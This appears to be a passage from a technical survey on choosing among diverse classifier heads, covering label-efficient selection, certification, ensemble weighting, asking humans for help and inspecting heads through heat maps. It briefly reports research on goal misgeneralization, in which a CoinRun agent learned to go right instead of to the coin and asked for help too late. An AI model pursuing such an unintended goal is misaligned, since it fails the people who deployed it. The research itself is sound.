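The chosen head's accuracy there was a little over 75%. In the target data the digit is unrelated to the vehicle, so a head that reads the digit is right about half the time. The accuracy gap is therefore roughly 0.25, for which the formula gives 141 random labels. A direct calculation gives about 20 for a 95% chance of choosing the right head, which is much closer to the measured 32. One label on a randomly drawn disputed input would select the vehicle head only about 75% of the time. Active querying needed only one label, which suggests that the vehicle head was more reliable where the two heads disagreed most confidently.

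In experiments with bird photographs, celebrity faces, chest X-rays and sentence pairs, Lee and colleagues found that the default of 16 labels was enough to pick the better of two heads. By direct calculation, labeling 16 randomly drawn disputed inputs gives a 95% chance of choosing the better head if it is right on 70% of such inputs, and a 79% chance if it is right on 60%. The default may therefore be too few when the heads are nearly tied, though it is more than enough when they have learned clearly different rules.

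The DivDis paper also compares DivDis with two methods that train on target labels. One trains an ordinary classifier on the source data and the labelled target examples together. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains an ordinary classifier first and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, such as waterbirds on land. Each method received between 4 and 128 labelled target examples on Waterbirds-CC and on a version of the celebrity faces with a complete correlation. DivDis with four labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128. Even with random querying, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the other two.

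A likely reason is that DivDis uses the four labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas refitting a last layer means setting a weight for every feature the network computes. The comparison does favour DivDis in one respect, because DivDis also trains on unlabelled target data and the alternatives do not. Counting only the labels is fair when unlabelled data are easy to collect and labels are hard to get.

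When developers tune a method's settings, they can also use labels without noticing. Many methods for handling misleading features need examples labeled by group. One of them, JTT, gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong. On the original Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when researchers tuned it with group labels and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. DivDis's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.0%. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings, so tuning need not use any target labels. On the original celebrity faces, DivDis reached only 55.0% with either tuning method, while JTT reached 81.1% with group labels.

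### Choosing among many finished models

Research on choosing among existing classifiers has measured how many labels are needed for much larger sets of candidates. These candidates are often close in accuracy, which makes the Hoeffding formula nearly useless. For 200 models, a tolerance of one percentage point and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 180,000 random labels, but far fewer are enough in practice.

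Model Selector saved up to 94% of labels when the goal was to find the very best model. Okanovic and colleagues also measured how many labels were needed to get within one percentage point of the best accuracy in every trial. The largest saving was then 72%, on a paraphrase recognition task, and the saving was above 40% on most of the 18 collections of models. At a tolerance of five points the saving often disappeared, and on a task about duplicate questions Model Selector needed 42% more labels than its best competitor. Many of the candidates were within five points of the best, so almost any selection method would have found one.

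Okanovic and colleagues set the method's assumed error rate, ε, without labels. They used the candidates' most common answer to each input as a provisional label, and kept the value of ε that best identified the winner under those labels. The values mostly fell between 0.36 and 0.48, far above the error rate of a good classifier. If two candidates start out equally likely, one needs 15 more correct answers than the other to reach a probability of 95% at ε = 0.45, compared with two more at ε = 0.1. The method uses these probabilities to pick inputs to label, and they aren't reliable estimates of the chance that the chosen candidate is right.

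The provisional labels were good enough for setting ε but not for choosing a model. The candidate that matched them best was 1 to 16 percentage points less accurate than the true best, depending on the collection. On readings from gas sensors that had drifted over time, Model Selector needed 24% more labels than the best competitor to get within one point of the best candidate's accuracy. It had set ε to 0.5, at which a label doesn't change the probabilities, so the method was in effect picking inputs at random.

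CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half of the 26 tasks that Kay and colleagues assembled, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80% of them. This is partly because CODA's starting ratings, which are based on agreement among the candidates, are already informative. Choosing by these ratings alone, without any labels, matched or beat the best existing label-free method on 20 of the 26 tasks.

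CODA did badly on the exceptions. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the models it chose over the first 100 labels were on average 22 percentage points less accurate than the best one, compared with under 4 points for random labelling. One category was much more common than the other, and CODA underestimated the imbalance. After about 70 labels it was selecting a model that gave the same answer to every sentence. On a task of detecting toxic comments, CODA at first underrated the best model, which was right on 98% of the common category but only 54% of the rare one. After 25 labels, CODA has probably found a good model, but the method doesn't show whether the task is one of the exceptions.

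### Probable and certified choices

A stricter standard is proof of which candidate would win if people labelled the entire pool. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies how many labels this proof requires. It calls a set of labels a certificate if the same candidate wins whatever the missing labels turn out to be. To check for one, a program gives every missing label the value that most helps a rival, and repeats this for each rival. If the leading candidate still wins each time, labelling can stop. The check covers every possible outcome, so it remains valid however the developer picked the inputs, including by active querying.

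In the bird example, once the bird head has been right on 251 of the 500 disputed pictures, the background head cannot catch up, so the smallest possible certificate has 251 labels. If people label disputed pictures in random order, it takes about 279 labels on average to reach a certificate, because the bird head gets some pictures wrong. The choice is already very likely to be correct after three labels. The other 276 rule out the possibility that the background head is right on nearly all the remaining pictures, which random sampling makes extremely unlikely.

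Labels on the disputed pictures are enough to certify accuracy, but not always enough to certify how well a model ranks its own answers. Some systems let a classifier answer only the inputs on which it is most confident and pass the others to a person. A high-confidence mistake is then worse than a low-confidence one. Kuboyama scores this with a measure called AUGRC, which accepts inputs one by one, from most to least confident, and tracks the share of the pool that is both accepted and wrong. The score is the average of that share over the whole process, and lower is better. In a pool of n inputs, a mistake at position r, counting from zero, adds (n − r − ½)/n² to the score. With 1,000 pictures, a mistake on the most confident one adds 1,999 times as much as a mistake on the least confident.

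Pictures on which the heads agree can now affect the result. Suppose both heads output "landbird" for a blurred picture of a waterbird. Both are wrong, but the head that gave "landbird" a lower probability gets a better score.

Kuboyama made 108 comparisons among sets of four or eight simple classifiers on nine datasets. The candidates disagreed on an average of 21% of the pool. Labels on those inputs were enough to identify the most accurate candidate in every comparison, but never the one with the best AUGRC. Certifying the best AUGRC required labels on another 41–42% of the pool, where all candidates agreed. In another test, with candidates built from different features, labels on the disputed inputs did not determine the best AUGRC in 53 of 54 comparisons.

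The smallest certificates for AUGRC averaged 56–57% of the pool, and finding them takes even more labels because nobody knows in advance which labels will help. The best query order that Kuboyama tried needed labels for about 80% of the pool, and random order needed about 95%. Model Selector's query order, which was designed to find the most accurate model quickly rather than to certify a confidence ranking, did no better than random. Better methods may not close the whole gap between the best query order and the smallest certificates. Kuboyama proves that any method must label almost all of a large pool when the candidates have identical predictions and unrelated confidence rankings, and their mistakes are independent of confidence.

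Developers can at least learn that a budget is too small before they label anything. Kuboyama's method calculates a minimum number of labels from the predictions and confidence rankings alone. It ruled out a budget of 20% of the pool in 96 of the 108 comparisons. Developers also need fewer labels if they accept a near-winner. Ten comparisons each covered three ways of measuring one image classifier's confidence on a pool of 10,000 photographs. Certifying the exact winner took 68–91% of the labels, while certifying a choice within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC took 50–67%.

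These results may overstate the difficulty for an ensemble like the bird example. Kuboyama's candidates were ordinary classifiers for the same task, whereas the bird and background heads differ greatly in accuracy. If mistakes are spread evenly over the confidence rankings, the background head's extra mistakes on disputed pictures add about 0.2 to its AUGRC. If the two rankings are also unrelated to each other, the pictures on which the heads agree can change the gap in AUGRC by at most about 0.08, whatever their labels. Labels on the disputed pictures would then be enough to show that the bird head is better on both accuracy and AUGRC.

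## Should one head be chosen, or several kept?

Once people have labelled a few pictures, a developer has to decide whether to keep the heads that got more of them wrong. In DivDis, Lee and colleagues keep only the most accurate head. The developer could instead average the heads, giving more weight to those that fit the labels better, or keep every head that is still plausible and ask a person whenever those heads disagree.

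In the bird example, the bird head alone makes 70 mistakes on the 1,000 pictures, 20 on pictures where the heads agree and 50 on pictures where they disagree. A person who labelled every disputed picture correctly would prevent those 50 mistakes, but would have to look at 500 pictures.

### Why a plain average can be worse than one head

A uniform average gives every head the same weight and needs no labels. It works well when the heads have learned the same rule and make unrelated mistakes. If three such heads are each right 90% of the time, at least two are right at once 97% of the time.

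Heads trained on completely correlated data may follow different rules, and averaging then mixes those rules. For the duck on grass, the bird head gives a waterbird probability of 0.98 and the background head gives 0.03. Their average is 0.505, so a slightly more confident background head would change the answer to "landbird". With six background heads and two bird heads, the average is 0.27 and the ensemble answers "landbird". If the same happens on every disputed picture, the ensemble is right on 53% of the pool, although each bird head alone would be right on 93%.

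Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, found a similar effect in reward models, which should give the better of two chatbot answers a higher score. They tested an ensemble of 100 heads on RewardBench, a collection of 27 datasets of paired answers. The uniform average of the heads preferred the better answer 87.1% of the time, and the best single head for each task did so 91.8% of the time. They used the test labels to find the best heads, so a developer with only a few labels should expect a smaller gain.

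### Weighting the heads by their mistakes

The method that Lee, Williams and colleagues propose, HyRe (short for Hypothesis Reweighting), starts with equal weights and changes them using a few labels from the setting of use. The weight of head k among K heads is:

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / (exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L_K))

Here Lₖ is head k's total loss on the labelled inputs. For classification, the loss is one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer, so Lₖ is the number of mistakes. Each mistake multiplies the head's weight by 1/e, about 0.37, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

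Suppose that after five labels the bird head has made no mistakes and the background head has made three. Their shares are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, which give weights of about 95% and 5%. The weighted probability that the duck on grass is a waterbird is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.03, or about 0.93. With these weights, the ensemble's answer can differ from the bird head's only where the bird head's probability is between about 0.475 and 0.525, so for two heads, weighting is almost the same as choosing one.

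Choosing the most accurate head and taking a weighted average differ more when many heads have learned the same wrong rule. With six background heads and two bird heads, one label on a disputed picture that the bird heads get right raises their combined weight from 25% to only 48%. The weighted average still leans towards the background, whereas choosing the most accurate head would select a bird head. A second such label raises the bird heads' weight to 71%.

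These weights match the probabilities in Model Selector when its assumed error rate ε is 0.27, because a wrong answer then counts 1/e times as much as a right one. Unlike Model Selector, HyRe also uses the weights to make predictions.

Lee, Williams and colleagues also varied how sharply the weights respond to mistakes by dividing the loss by a number τ, called the temperature. At τ = 0.01, nearly all the weight goes to the head with the fewest mistakes, or to several heads if they tie, which is close to choosing one head. On a group of RewardBench tasks, this setting gave an accuracy of 92.9% with either one label or 20. The usual setting, τ = 1, gave 92.7% with one label and 93.7% with 20. Among 100 heads of similar quality, the one that scores best on 20 labels may do so by luck, and spreading the weight over several heads reduces the harm from relying on it.

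### Why the loss should have a limit

Developers often train classifiers with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so if a person mislabels a picture on which the bird head is very confident, that one label can outweigh several correct ones.

For example, suppose the bird head gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on each of three disputed pictures, and the background head gives it 0.3. A person then labels the duck on grass "landbird" by mistake. The bird head gives that label a probability of 0.02, and the background head gives it 0.97. If the loss counts mistakes, the bird head makes one mistake and the background head makes three, so the bird head's weight is 88%. With cross-entropy, its weight is only 21%.

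Experiments on three RewardBench datasets fit this explanation. With ten labels, counting mistakes raised accuracy on one dataset from 58.6% to 71.3%, while cross-entropy raised it to 62.3%. Counting mistakes also did better on the other two. With a single label, however, cross-entropy did better on two of the three datasets, perhaps because it uses the heads' confidence and so gets more information from each label.

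### What HyRe gains from a few labels

HyRe adds its 100 heads to an existing reward model. For a model with two billion parameters, the heads add 550,000 parameters (0.03%) and less than 1% more computation. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random function and a trainable one. To fit the training data, the trainable functions have to correct for different random functions, so the heads can differ on other inputs.

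Unlike DivDis, HyRe has no training term that rewards disagreement. Lee, Williams and colleagues explain that in early experiments such terms tended to produce diverse but inaccurate heads, though they give no figures.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with separate weights for each dataset.

| Reward model | Original model | Uniform average | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
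| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

With one label per dataset, the smaller model did worse than the uniform average. With five, it beat the original model by only 0.1 percentage points. It used 135 labels across the 27 datasets, while the original model used none.

The paper reports a 20% improvement in reward-model accuracy across 32 tasks, each representing a different set of preferences, such as the reading level a user wants. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) found that, for a set of 29 rewards, weights inferred from 500 judgements can also beat equal weights. The judges representing two simulated users each preferred the system trained with their own user's weights, in 98% and 85% of decided comparisons.

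HyRe can also shift one ensemble between conflicting aims. On a dataset that rates answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, the uniform average scored 66.3% on helpfulness and 50.9% on harmlessness. Weights based on harmlessness labels raised the harmlessness score to 57.7% and lowered the helpfulness score to 64.2%. Retraining the model on harmlessness data raised its harmlessness score to 73.3% but lowered its helpfulness score to 32.1%.

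HyRe was much less useful on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the inputs change between training and use. It raised accuracy on tissue slides from new hospitals from 71.5% to 75.2%, but on four other datasets, including wildlife photographs and satellite images, scores changed by no more than 0.1 points. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had learned what those datasets required, and weighting cannot supply a rule that every head lacks. Since HyRe's heads were not trained to disagree, this result is weak evidence about how weighting would work with DivDis.

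### Acting only where the plausible heads agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a rule for when a program that acts in place of a person, called the demonstrator, should ask a person. The program has a set of models of the demonstrator that each give a probability to every possible action. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the program gives more weight to the models that predicted the action. In the bird example, the models are the heads and the actions are the two labels.

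The program ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 95% and 5%, a threshold of α = 0.01 keeps both heads, and α = 0.1 drops the background head.

For each action, the program then takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the program asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability:

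P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ minₖ fₖ(a)

For the duck on grass, the heads' lower waterbird probability is 0.03 and their lower landbird probability is 0.02, so the program asks with probability 1 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.95. If both heads gave the same label a probability near 1, the program would hardly ever ask. With two heads and two labels, the chance of asking equals the distance between the heads' predictions, which is also the DivDis score for active querying.

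Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time, provided the true model of the demonstrator is in the set. If that model starts with weight w, it also stays plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. For two models with equal starting weights and α = 0.005, this is 99%. The bound on questions is very loose, however:

E[Σₜ P(ask at step t)³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

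A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about a billion, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a pool of 1,000 pictures.

A simulation required far fewer questions. A program with about half a million models recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. It consulted the human agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

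Another theorem limits the chance of harmful events. If the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause an event, the program is also unlikely to cause it while the true model remains plausible. This bound is loose too. For the two models above, even over a single step, it is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below roughly 10⁻⁴³⁰.

The assumption that one model is exactly right rarely holds for trained heads. The bird head, for example, is wrong on 10% of disputed pictures. With HyRe's weights and α = 0.01, the background head stops being plausible once the bird head leads by five correct answers, which takes about six questions on average. The program then stops asking questions and makes the bird head's mistakes. To prevent them, it would have to keep the background head and continue asking.

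### When agreement is misleading

A larger set of plausible rules makes agreement rarer. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a 2010 result in which a program that answers only when all remaining rules agree ends up answering nothing. Large neural networks can have this problem because they can express many rules that fit the source data.

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, avoids this by limiting how quickly a head's output can change. A network maps each picture to a point, and a head's margin there is the score of its chosen label minus the next highest score. If the margin at a labelled cow is at least 2 and can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, every permitted head outputs "cow" within a distance of 4. The program answers inside such regions and abstains elsewhere. This covers all heads that satisfy the limit, including ones nobody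 has trained, but it guarantees only that they agree. If the network places a cow on sand very close to a labelled camel, the heads may all output "camel".

A small ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In the bird example, the program would never ask about the 20 pictures that both heads get wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which eight answers from language models all agreed. A score based on the final agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.512, barely better than chance. Showing the models evidence against their answer worked better, as wrong answers then changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3–5.5%.

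For systems that write text, exact agreement is too rare to be useful. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same text. Its program draws a text from a randomly chosen model and is less likely to accept the text if some models give it a low probability. After R rejections, the program abstains. Its chance of producing an unsafe text is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where the user chooses s.

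Suppose one of two models writes a harmful text half the time, and the other does so once in a million times. Picking a model at random produces a harmful text 25% of the time. With s = 1 and R = 10, the program produces one at most once in 100,000 times. If the models otherwise behave identically, the program abstains only about 0.1% of the time. Real language models often give the same text different probabilities, though, so the program may abstain much more often.

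### Tests of asking for help

A program that relies on one head may ask for help too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to go right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere. The agent did better when it asked an expert program for help whenever it was uncertain, but it usually asked only after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain.

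The agent apparently did not represent the coin internally, so its uncertainty could not reflect the coin's position. In principle, a head that goes to the coin and a head that goes right would disagree as soon as the agent reached the coin, but Trinh and colleagues did not test such an ensemble.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more complicated methods in several. A method trained on the test environments did much better, so there were better times to ask than the practical methods chose. The practical methods used one agent's confidence, a detector of unusual inputs or chance, and none used disagreement between heads.

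More recent language-model agents also have trouble deciding when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed information agents needed for their tasks and let them ask a person for it. Agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved its results, including on kinds of task it had not been trained on.

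### Costs of the three approaches

The table compares the approaches in the bird example, assuming that people always answer correctly.

| Approach | Labels from people | Mistakes on 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average of six background heads and two bird heads | 0 | 470 |
| Bird head alone, after selection | 3 | 70 |
| Bird and background heads, weighted 95% and 5% | 5 | about 70 |
| Both heads, asking about every disputed picture | 500 | 20 |

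Choosing one head is best when the heads follow clearly different rules and a few labels can show which rule is right. It also leaves the developer with only one rule to inspect. Keeping several heads and weighting them is more useful when many are about equally good, or when each has learned part of what a user wants. This takes little extra computation if the heads share a network, but much more if each head is a separate network.

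If the better head is right on a share p of disputed inputs, asking a person about one of them prevents a mistake with probability 1 − p. Asking is therefore worthwhile when a mistake is more than 1/(1 − p) times as bad as an extra question. This threshold is ten times for the bird head and 2.5 times for a head that is right on 60% of disputed inputs. The burden of a question can also change from hour to hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that when several agents share one person's attention, whether an agent should ask depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need.

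The case for asking is stronger when some mistakes cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can perform almost as well as its human mentor here while asking less and less often. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, so it does not need a set of models that includes the right one. But the proven limit on its total shortfall grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions this is T^0.95, so the limit on the average shortfall per step falls very slowly.

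Asking a person during use may also be the only option if the heads agree on every input available beforehand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on situations that distinguish the intended goal from others, and suggests that developers without such situations may need a different approach, such as asking for help. A developer who keeps both heads can still ask a person when the heads first disagree.

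## Can a person choose by inspecting the heads?

A developer can sometimes tell two heads apart by examining what each one responds to, without labelling any target inputs. Lee and colleagues describe this as a third way to select a head in DivDis, besides active and random querying. Inspection may help even when the heads agree on every input in the pool. The developer can study heat maps of the regions that drive each head, compare images that the heads classify differently, or read a description of each head's rule.

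### Heat maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) measures how strongly each visual pattern in a late layer of an image network affects the score for a chosen label. It then adds up maps of where each pattern occurs, weighted by the pattern's effect, and shows the total as a heat map over the picture.

Lee and colleagues tried this on their digit and vehicle task. In the source data, every handwritten 0 appears beside a car and every handwritten 1 beside a truck, so the digit and the vehicle each predict the label perfectly. They drew one source image at random and made a map for each of two heads. Both heads output the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. The vehicle was the intended feature, so this single image was enough to select a head.

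The task made the choice unusually easy. The digit and the vehicle occupy separate parts of the image, so even a coarse map shows which one a head uses. Lee and colleagues also knew the right answer beforehand. They suggest that a program could instead compare the maps with the outlines people have already drawn around objects in collections such as ImageNet. In the bird example, it would measure how much of each head's map falls inside the bird's outline, but someone would still have to specify that the bird is what matters.

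People can use heat maps to pick the better of two networks. *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016) showed workers maps from AlexNet and from VGG-16, a more reliable network, for an object that both had recognised. The workers rated VGG-16 as clearly more reliable when the maps came from a sharper version of Grad-CAM, but only slightly more reliable with an older kind of map. But VGG-16 was better at the same task, so this does not show that people can spot a network that has learned an unintended rule.

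Some heat maps highlight a feature whether or not the network relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where it no longer predicted the label.

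Clark and colleagues then applied five popular methods that score the importance of each pixel. All five highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The importance maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Grad-CAM was not tested and may be less prone to this error.

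In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with a text tag on photographs of dogs. They compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. With the simplest heat-map method, maps from a network that relied on the tag scored 0.71, and maps from a network that ignored it scored 0.76. These maps would have given a person no good reason to suspect one network more than the other.

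Changing the picture is a more direct check. To confirm which networks relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to pictures and measured how often the output switched to the breed that had appeared with the tag in training. They classified a network as relying on the tag if the output switched more than 85% of the time. To use this test, a person must already suspect a particular feature, but a heat map can at least suggest one.

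### Pictures that the heads sort differently

According to an apocryphal story, the Pentagon once trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it learned to detect the weather instead. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a post for the company Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the mistake. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. They then sorted 30 of the training pictures by how confidently the classifier output "tank", which separated the tanks from the forests perfectly.

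They next sorted 30 unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less correlated. Pictures with and without tanks were now mixed along the row, and most of those at the "tank" end had no tank. This suggested that the classifier was responding to brightness.

Aligned AI's program also produced a second classifier that fit the training labels in a different way. To find out what it had learned, Leask and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. Two pictures were enough to show that the second classifier was detecting tanks: one that only the first classifier identified as a tank, and one that only the second did. Labels on those two pictures would have selected the second classifier too, but a developer who can name the rules also knows which pictures the rejected classifier will get wrong.

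The post does not explain how the program found the second classifier. Leask and colleagues also knew what to look for, because they had built the link with brightness into the data. People without this knowledge may find the rule harder to spot.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested people who did not know what to look for, using pictures they had created of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The classifier relied mainly on the legs, but it had also learned to use the animal's colour and the shape of its body parts. Changing the legs flipped the classifier's output in 42% of pictures, compared with 7% for colour and 4% for shape.

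The 240 participants had to decide which attributes mattered to the classifier. Some saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Others saw pictures that a program had altered step by step to change the classifier's output. The rest saw groups of pictures with highlighted regions that stood for concepts inside the network. People did better with the grid than with the concepts. The altered pictures were about as useful as the grid overall, although people judged some attributes more accurately with them.

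Even with sorted pictures, many people miss a feature that influences a classifier only weakly. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier study of 30 people, 83% correctly confirmed the main feature, but only 43% noticed that the classifier also used colour, and only 47% noticed that it used the animal's rotation. The designers had deliberately made these influences subtle. A head that responds only to the background would be much easier to notice, because changing the background would change its output far more often.

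### Descriptions and corrections in words

A person can also describe what a classifier gets wrong. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a tool that shows labelled pictures from one category, with the classifier's correct answers on the left and its errors on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A separate model scores how well each picture matches the user's phrase, and the tool shows how well the phrase separates the errors from the correct answers. The user can then try a better phrase.

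Clarify uses the phrase to divide the training pictures of that category into two sets, D₁ for those that match and D₂ for those that don't. It then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise the larger of the two average losses:

max(L(f, D₁), L(f, D₂))

For example, if a bird classifier often fails on waterbirds in forests, grouping pictures by the phrase "forest" separates those pictures from the ones of waterbirds at sea. Low losses on the sea pictures can then no longer offset high losses on the forest pictures.

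In a study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. On the original Waterbirds data, retraining with each person's best phrase gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training. On a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, the average was 83.6%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked each person's best phrase by its worst-group accuracy, which takes extra labels to measure. Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.0% to 84.1%.

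Many participants identified the background, with words such as "forest", "trees" and "water". Others wrote "eyes" or "humans", which have little to do with the error the benchmark was designed to produce. Some noticed problems the researchers had not known about, such as the classifier's trouble with "dirty blonde" and bleached hair.

Lee, Lam and colleagues also used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 weaknesses. The classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings, for instance, but missed those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

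Clarify requires labelled pictures that the classifier gets wrong. When the correlation in the source data is complete, the classifier gets almost none of the held-out source pictures wrong, so a user would have nothing to describe. A developer with a diverse ensemble could instead display pictures on which the heads agree beside pictures on which they disagree, and ask what distinguishes the two groups, which would require no labels. In the bird example, a person might notice that the heads disagree on pictures of ducks on grass and songbirds over water.

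Programs can write the descriptions too. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the stretches of sound that drive an audio classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models caption these clips, and another language model looks for recurring concepts in the captions. A person can then check whether the concepts belong to the category.

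*DEXTER* (2025) explains image classifiers in words and pictures. For one network's "dog sled" category, none of the five most important features included a sled. A person needs no special training to see that something is wrong. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the classifiers themselves work with concepts people can recognise. Users mark concepts that seem irrelevant, such as snow in a classifier for wolves, so that developers can remove them.

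### Tests of explanations with people

People can find an explanation persuasive even when it doesn't help them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 participants in 19 studies. In one study, 50 people saw a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM maps, each showing a network's evidence for a different species, with the species names hidden. They picked the map for the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

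In another study, participants saw one prediction at a time with its map and accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions as correct. A wrong prediction can evidently have a convincing map, so a developer should not select a head because its map looks sensible on one disputed picture. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate maps for trust and sufficiency, but such ratings do not test whether anyone can detect a wrong rule.

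People did better when they could learn a network's rule from several examples. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) with a network that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five different pictures with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new ones. In the last round, people who studied the pictures without heat maps were right 62.9% of the time. Those who also saw Grad-CAM heat maps while studying were right 84.1% of the time, although they saw no maps during the test.

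This is the most encouraging result for using heat maps to select a head. The network was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants saw many cases where the background suggested the wrong animal. A developer who studies disputed inputs would see the same kind of case.

The user study by Adebayo and colleagues was less encouraging. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In half of the design, the classifiers relied on an unintended feature. One group of participants was warned about such features, but the other was not. The table shows the median ratings for the classifiers that relied on an unintended feature.

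| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people doubt the classifiers more but not reject them. With a warning, only the people who used TCAV rejected them. TCAV measures how much a concept affects the output, but the user has to supply the concept, so it is little help in finding a feature that nobody suspects.

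Participants may have noticed more than the rating scale recorded. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about features instead. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the broad conclusion from Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown unintended features.

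A developer with two heads has an advantage over the participants in these studies, who mostly judged one classifier at a time. The developer can get a hint about the unintended feature from the pictures on which the heads disagree, and only has to decide which of two rules is better. It is uncertain how much this helps, because none of these studies had people choose between heads trained to disagree.

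### Choosing between programs by their outputs

Programmers face a similar choice when a language model writes several programs for the same request. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues compared ways of helping them choose with a tool called TiCoder in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). TiCoder picks a test that splits the candidate programs as evenly as possible, asks the user what the right behaviour is, and discards the programs that behave differently.

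Fifteen programmers each worked on three tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, only one of them correct. The programmers completed 40% of tasks correctly when they just read and ran the candidates. They reached 84% when TiCoder first showed them two tests with a proposed output and asked whether each test should pass. When TiCoder instead asked them to supply the outputs, they reached 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 40%. The programmers reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder.

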